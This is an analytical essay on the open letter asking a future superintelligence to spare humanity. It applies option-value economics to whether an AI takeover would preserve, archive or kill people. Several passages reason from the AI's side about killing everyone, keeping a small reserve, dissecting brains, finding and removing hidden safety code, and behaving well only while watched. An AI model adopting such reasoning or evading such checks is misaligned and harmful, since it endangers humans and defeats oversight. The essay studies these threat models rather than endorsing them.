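Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter asking a superintelligence to spare humanity even if it feels no friendliness towards us. They point out that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, perhaps including a reason to want humans.

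James Miller, the economist who led the project, thinks reasons of this kind may be our best hope. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), he put humanity's chance of survival at 10% to 40%.

Developers train AIs on text from the internet, and one commenter thought there was a small chance that letters written to a superintelligence could influence an AI whose goals were still forming. Such letters may seem pointless if the reader is already superintelligent, since it could think of the good arguments itself and see through the bad ones.

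Miller and colleagues ask whether the AI is sure that keeping humans would cost more than killing them and bringing them back. A critic published a long reply, complaining that they gave no figures. In the example above, the figures favour the critic. Suppose the AI could store everything it needed to recreate humans for 0.1, and recreating them would cost k. It would have to do so only if they turned out to be useful, so this plan is worth:

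−0.1 + 0.05 × (100 − 1 − k) = 4.85 − 0.05k

Killing everyone is the better plan for the superintelligence as long as k is less than 18, meaning that bringing humanity back would take less than 18 times the resources needed to keep it for a period.

The calculation assumes that the new humans would know whatever made the old ones valuable, but children raised by machines from stored genomes might not. It also assumes that the AI could definitely recreate people. Miller and colleagues ask the AI to at least make sure of this before killing anyone.

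The critic also objects that the AI wouldn't need many humans, just as people don't need to support a billion three-toed sloths to conserve the species. He suggests the AI could keep a few thousand people in a space habitat and turn off the life support if they caused trouble.

Suppose the AI kept eight million people instead of eight billion. If it gave up proportionally less to keep them, 0.001 per period, and they held 95% of the information, keeping them would be worth about 4.75, compared with 3.95 for keeping everyone.

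In the simplest economic models, the best choice is always to preserve everything or nothing, because each additional acre is worth as much as the last. That probably isn't true of people, since the eight-billionth person would teach an AI much less than the first. Some economists have doubted that the prospect of learning favours preservation when the benefits aren't proportional to the amount preserved. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that it usually does. But even if that is right, preserving more could mean keeping eight million people instead of none.

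### What a record can't hold

An AI might not have to keep anyone alive. Suppose it could make an archive, at a one-time loss of 0.1, that held a share r of the information humans might provide. The archive would be worth 0.05 × 100r − 0.1, or 5r − 0.1. It would be worth more than keeping all of humanity if r were more than 0.81.

| Chance that humans hold the information | Cost of keeping them per period | Value of keeping them | Share an archive must hold to be the better choice |
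|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.98 | 54% |
| 5% | 1 | 3.95 | 81% |
| 50% | 1 | 48.5 | 97% |
| 5% | 4 | 0.80 | 18% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 4.79 | 98% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 4.95 | Even a perfect archive is worse |

The archive has to hold more of the information to be the better choice if humans take few resources to keep or are likely to be useful. It would have to hold about 97% to be a better choice than the reserve of eight million people, because the reserve uses so few resources. So the AI's choice depends on what it could learn from living people but not from a record.

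Fisher and Hanemann (1989) discuss a similar case in *Option Value*. In the 1970s, botanists found a wild relative of corn in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. It grows back every year without replanting and is immune to several major corn viruses. Fisher and Hanemann point out that plant breeders had a better chance of success with the living habitat than they would have had with a single specimen. In their partly hypothetical calculation, the chance to learn more was worth $328 million, so nobody should have developed the land for an immediate gain smaller than that.

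Living culture is one thing a record might miss. Tevfik Esenç, the last fluent speaker of the Caucasian language Ubykh, died in 1992. Linguists had recorded him for years, but they can no longer ask him whether a new sentence sounds natural. A community of speakers could answer such questions and keep changing the language.

A detailed enough record might answer them too. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might preserve our brains "in amber", or store a digital file of how our atoms were arranged. If it could run such a file of Esenç, it could ask the copy new questions. An AI that couldn't yet make such records would have a reason to keep people alive until it could, but it would need people less as its records improved.

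No archive made today could hold the future history of humanity, so an AI that wanted to follow it, and wasn't satisfied with simulated histories, would have to keep people alive. But that would continue to use resources. If the resources used in each period are worth 1 to the AI and the new history is worth only 0.5, it should stop keeping people alive, even though there will always be more to learn.

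Conscious experience is the hardest case. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He argued that she would learn something new when she first saw a ripe tomato, though he later changed his mind. If his original argument was right, an AI could have an archive of every physical fact about human brains and still not know what coffee tastes like to us.

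But living humans could only describe the taste to the AI, which could record their descriptions. To find out more, it might have to connect itself to a human brain or build something that had the same experience. The critic of the letter suggests that an AI interested in dreams and psychedelic experiences could keep a collection of brains without the rest of the people. So consciousness may give the AI a reason to keep something alive, but not to let anyone lead a normal life.

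### How long the uncertainty would last

One commenter replied to the letter in the voice of an AI that wanted only to make squiggles. This AI said it would probably keep humans in some form until it knew they were no help, but warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long".

Suppose there is a 5% chance that humans hold a secret worth 100 to an AI, and that if they do, each century of study has a 50% chance of revealing it. A century of study uses resources worth 1. The expected gain from the first century is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, so the AI should study them. If it finds nothing, the chance that there is a secret falls to about 2.6%, and the expected gain from a second century is 1.3. If it fails again, the chance falls to 1.3%, and the expected gain from a third century is only 0.65. The AI should therefore stop after two centuries, even though there is still a 1.3%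 chance that the secret exists.

The less upkeep people need, the longer the AI should continue studying them. If upkeep is 0.001 per century, it would study the reserve for twelve centuries. An AI that thought faster could make the same number of attempts in much less time.

Waiting could also be the wrong choice from the start. Arrow and Fisher said that people should count the lost options against an irreversible act, not that they should avoid every such act. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where it may be impossible to recover the money spent on prevention, or to undo the damage from delay. An AI that waited might lose galaxies that were moving out of its reach, or give people time to build a rival that could destroy it.

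The original argument also assumes that the AI can learn without destroying anything. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that learning sometimes requires destruction. For example, an oil company may have to drill into the seabed to find out whether there is oil under it. If destruction is the only way to learn, uncertainty becomes a reason to destroy at least a little. An AI might take some brains apart to find out whether the rest were worth keeping.

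Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied cases in which destroying more makes learning more likely. They found that this can sometimes lead to more preservation, because someone who would otherwise have destroyed everything destroys only part of it as a test. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that would otherwise have killed everyone might kill only some people as a test.

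Miller and colleagues point out that an AI might also be unsure of its own goals, because training could have given it goals it doesn't fully understand. They ask it not to exterminate us until it is extremely confident that it understands them. This is a good reason to delay, since an AI that mistook its own goal could irreparably damage what it really wanted. The critic accepts this as a reason not to kill every human, but says it gives the AI no reason to keep billions of us. It would also stop being a reason once the AI understood its goals.

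### Might it be taking a test?

The letter warns the AI that it could be in a simulation built to see how it treats people. This is less far-fetched for an AI than for a person, because developers train and test AIs in artificial environments. Miller and colleagues also imagine a future in which humans have built a safe superintelligence and spend countless years playing games set in our time. Our time would then have one real version and a huge number of simulated ones, and an AI might not be able to tell whether it was in the real one.

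Suppose a superintelligence thinks there is a 1% chance of a future with a million simulations of AIs like it. It could compare the expected number of simulated AIs, 10,000, with the one real AI, which puts its chance of being in a simulation at about 99.99%. Or it could multiply the 1% chance of that future by its chance of being simulated if that future exists, which is close to 100%. That gives about 1%. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, but even a 1% chance might be reason enough to spare humans if doing so took only a billionth of the AI's resources.

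The AI would also need something to lose. If it wanted real paperclips, it might not mind if someone switched off a world of simulated ones. The testers would have to be able to offer it something it cared about, such as a factory in the real world, and it would have to believe they would keep their promise.

The critic calls such arguments religion aimed at AI. They do resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. The usual objection is that a different god might reward the opposite behaviour. Similarly, AIs might be running the simulation to see whether humans enslave machines. These possibilities don't necessarily cancel out, though, because human descendants would have an obvious reason to test whether an AI was safe for humans. The AI might reasonably think such a test was more likely than one that rewarded it for killing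 people.

A test of whether the AI was kind would give it a reason to let people live well and freely, which is the outcome most people hope for. Keeping an archive or a crowded reserve wouldn't be enough, unless the examiners would accept that. If they wanted only to watch human history, they might not care whether the people in it were happy. An AI that behaved well only because it might be watched would also have no reason to continue once it was sure that no one was watching.

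The letter also suggests that somebody may have hidden code in the AI that would harm it if it attacked humans. This could make a cautious AI leave people alone for a time, but the AI would also have a reason to find and remove the code.

### Would aliens care?

A superintelligence that spread through space might meet other civilisations. Miller and colleagues suggest that aliens would be more likely to trust an AI that had treated its makers well, and that humans could serve as its ambassadors. Aliens who had picked up our radio signals might know if the AI had killed the original humans and made new ones to act as ambassadors.

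If sparing humans uses only a billionth of the AI's resources, it could be worthwhile even if the AI thinks it's unlikely to benefit. A one-in-a-million chance of meeting aliens whose cooperation would increase its resources by 1% would give an expected gain of ten times the resources used. But this counts in favor of sparing us only if the aliens would cooperate more because the AI had done so. The critic expects most of them to be machines, which might not care what happened to the AI's makers. They might also reason that an AI that had spared humans only to impress them would betray them as soon as it benefited from doing so.

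If aliens judged the AI by how it treated us, the AI would have a reason to give us good lives. If they only wanted to meet humans, keeping a small population would be enough. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, aliens might compensate an AI for keeping humans alive. The AI might even expect compensation from beings it could never meet, if each side could predict what the other would do. This is called acausal trade. In either case, what the AI preserved would depend on what the other side wanted.

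Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version in which the AI sells information. It keeps records of the people who once lived, and its probes eventually meet aliens with a superintelligence of their own. The aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for purposes we can't guess, and they decide whether those humans live well. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity gets to keep living after such an AI takes over, but they don't consider it a happy one. The AI has a reason to keep the records, which it can copy and send at the speed of light, but not the people themselves.

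### Humans as evidence about other civilisations

An AI might also study humans to prepare for aliens it hadn't met. Even an AI with no curiosity, whose only goal was to make gold, would have to plan for a civilisation that could take the gold away. Humans are the only example it has of a species that evolved naturally and built advanced machines. By studying how humans did it, the AI might learn how often this happens and what goals the resulting machines tend to have.

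This is a strong reason to keep good records of human history, because losing them could leave the AI unprepared for a dangerous enemy. It is a weaker reason to keep living people. The AI could observe a generation in great detail and then run simulations. It could also study apes, create other intelligent species, or examine the history of AI, from which it might learn more about the machines it was likely to meet.

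A superintelligence might keep a small population of living humans in case its records had missed something, but the AI would have to stay hidden so that its presence would not distort the evidence.
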